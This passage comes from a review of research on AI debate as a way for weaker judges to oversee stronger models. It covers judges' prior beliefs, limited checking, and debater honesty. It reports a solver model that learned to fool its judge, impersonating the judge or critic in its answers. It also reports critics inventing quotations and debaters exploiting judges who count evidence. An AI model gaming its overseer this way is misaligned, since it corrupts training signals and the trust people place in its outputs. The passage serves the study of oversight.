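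Khan and colleagues expect that when debaters have no evidence a judge can check, a liar could invent another story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Claims that judges already have opinions about

In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, since almost nobody has an opinion about a character in an obscure science fiction story. But people often come to real disputes with their minds partly made up.

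*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held skeptical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources the experimenters supplied, and the judges could ask questions. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

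| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Its lead over consultancy, shown in the last column, is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised that of the skeptics. Debate's 4.7-point lead among skeptics is small enough to be due to chance.

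An opponent helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from switching to the wrong answer. Mainstream judges made that switch in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges of either kind who started out right stayed right only about half the time.

Before anyone had argued, the judges' answers were already right 63% of the time, an honest advantage of about 26 points. The sources and arguments raised accuracy to 70%, an advantage of 40 points, so they added only about 14. Quotations added much more in the story experiments, where judges started with almost no idea of the answer. One likely reason for the difference is that most people can't easily tell what a medical study implies, even when someone cites it correctly.

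Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so those results don't show how debate affects people with strong views about the climate.

### When a little checking makes judges worse

Checking helps a judge only if they check the right thing and understand the result. One small experiment tested this with three fictional continents. An AI system wrote a page-long description of each, along with 106 questions, such as whether a blockade had helped or harmed one state's economy compared with its rival's.

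Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, read the description and argued for opposite answers. The judge couldn't read the description, but could ask another copy of the model a limited number of times whether the text supported a particular statement. The larger judge was the same model as the debaters, and the smaller one had about a ninth as many parameters.

| Questions the judge could ask | Liar's wins with the larger judge | Liar's wins with the smaller judge |
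|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-question figure, which comes from 39. With one question, the larger judge got 28 debates wrong instead of 6.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from bad answers to its questions. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a state had paid a fine without dispute. The text said that the state had paid but didn't mention whether anyone objected. The model should have replied that the text didn't address the statement, but it replied "no", which made a largely true statement look false.

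The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. It picked one of the liar's true but irrelevant statements, confirmed it, and took this as support for the liar's answer. In terms of Bayes' rule, the trace it verified had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The larger judge did surprisingly well with no questions, given that a judge who can check nothing should learn very little. A sample exchange suggests that the debaters helped by giving the judge agreed facts to reason from. The liar conceded that the blockaded state's new iron industry had overtaken its old bronze industry, and merely called this misleading. Better liars would presumably deny more of these facts, and the ability to check would then matter more.

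People can also do a lot of checking without judging any better. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban, then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also had research suggestions from GPT-4, which didn't help overall.

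In an earlier test with 192 people and an older model, those who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a one-turn debate were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have done about as well by accepting its answers. A judge who looks mainly for confirmation will also find it for many false answers, because false answers usually fit some of the traces.

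### Problems the judge can see but not solve

By 2026, researchers were paying more attention to tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, but the judge is less able than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic accepted or rejected it. The judge, a weaker model, received both the problem and the solution and classified the solution as right or wrong.

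Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five model pairings tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It made no difference in the other two. Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. For example, a critic might name an input that makes the program fail, or an example in the puzzle that the proposed rule doesn't fit.

A failing input is even stronger evidence than a smoking gun, because a correct program would never fail on it. The judge can work through that one case instead of trusting the critic. This may be why removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, since there is little left to discuss once the critic has pointed to the failure. But even a good objection did little to help judges who didn't check it.

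*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested what happens when a model learns from such verdicts. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker one judged the solutions without access to the correct answers. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

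Training with a critic largely prevented this. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers would have given 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra 2 points, since developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

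Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length, so the experimenters set one. Even with the limit, the critic tended to object to correct solutions. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, which the judge could have caught by checking the solution it had been given. The solver, when allowed to reply, partly used its replies to accuse the critic and write in capital letters, but letting it reply still helped the weakened judge.

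These two studies are less informative about circumstantial evidence than the digit and story experiments. An error in a program or a calculation can be found by inspecting the work, and a single error can refute the answer. Traces of a past event are rarely so conclusive.

### Evidence or poor lying?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examines how a debater's beliefs affect its success, using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers first asked four models for their views several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other before a weaker AI judge.

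The models did better when defending their own beliefs, but this can't be because the truth had better evidence, since these questions have no agreed answers. Yet when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the arguments against the debater's beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance. So the models may not have been bad at arguing for views they disagreed with, and it isn't clear why they did worse in those debates.

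Khan and colleagues report that the AI debaters in their story experiments often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which is partly why the team chose wrong answers that were easier to defend. They also warn that the models' training had encouraged honesty. Some of the measured advantage of honest debaters may therefore disappear with models that lie readily. The digit experiment and the debates between people are better evidence of how honest debaters fare against opponents willing to argue for a falsehood, because the search program had no beliefs and the student debaters were used to defending positions they hadn't chosen.

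### The number and independence of traces

Apart from the digit experiment, these studies provide little evidence about how the number of traces affects the honest advantage. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, with more rounds giving debaters more chances to quote. The extra rounds didn't make AI judges more accurate, and they made weaker judges less accurate. But longer debates also contain more argument, so the result doesn't show that the extra quotations were useless.

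In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, the writers chose how many extracts to include. For each additional extract supporting an answer, judges were about 4 percentage points more likely to pick it. The writers may have found more extracts for better-supported answers, but the pattern also suggests that judges partly counted extracts instead of weighing them, which a liar could exploit by presenting several weak ones.

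None of these experiments varied how independent the traces were. The pixels came from the same picture and the quotations from the same story, with no comparison to traces from separate sources. The experiments therefore don't test the most important assumption in the theory of stable arguments.

A modified story experiment could test whether a debater points out that the opponent's witnesses share a source, and whether the judge then gives their statements less weight. The debaters would read a file of witness statements about an invented event, and the judge would see only the statements they quoted. In one version of the file, five witnesses saw the event separately. In the other, four of them were repeating what the fifth had told them, and a document in the file shows this. The five statements would read the same in both versions, but in the second they would sometimes all be wrong.

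If the shared source lowered judges' accuracy from 85% to 75%, an experiment with about 250 debates of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 500 debates in total, twice as many as the 250 debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran with human debaters.
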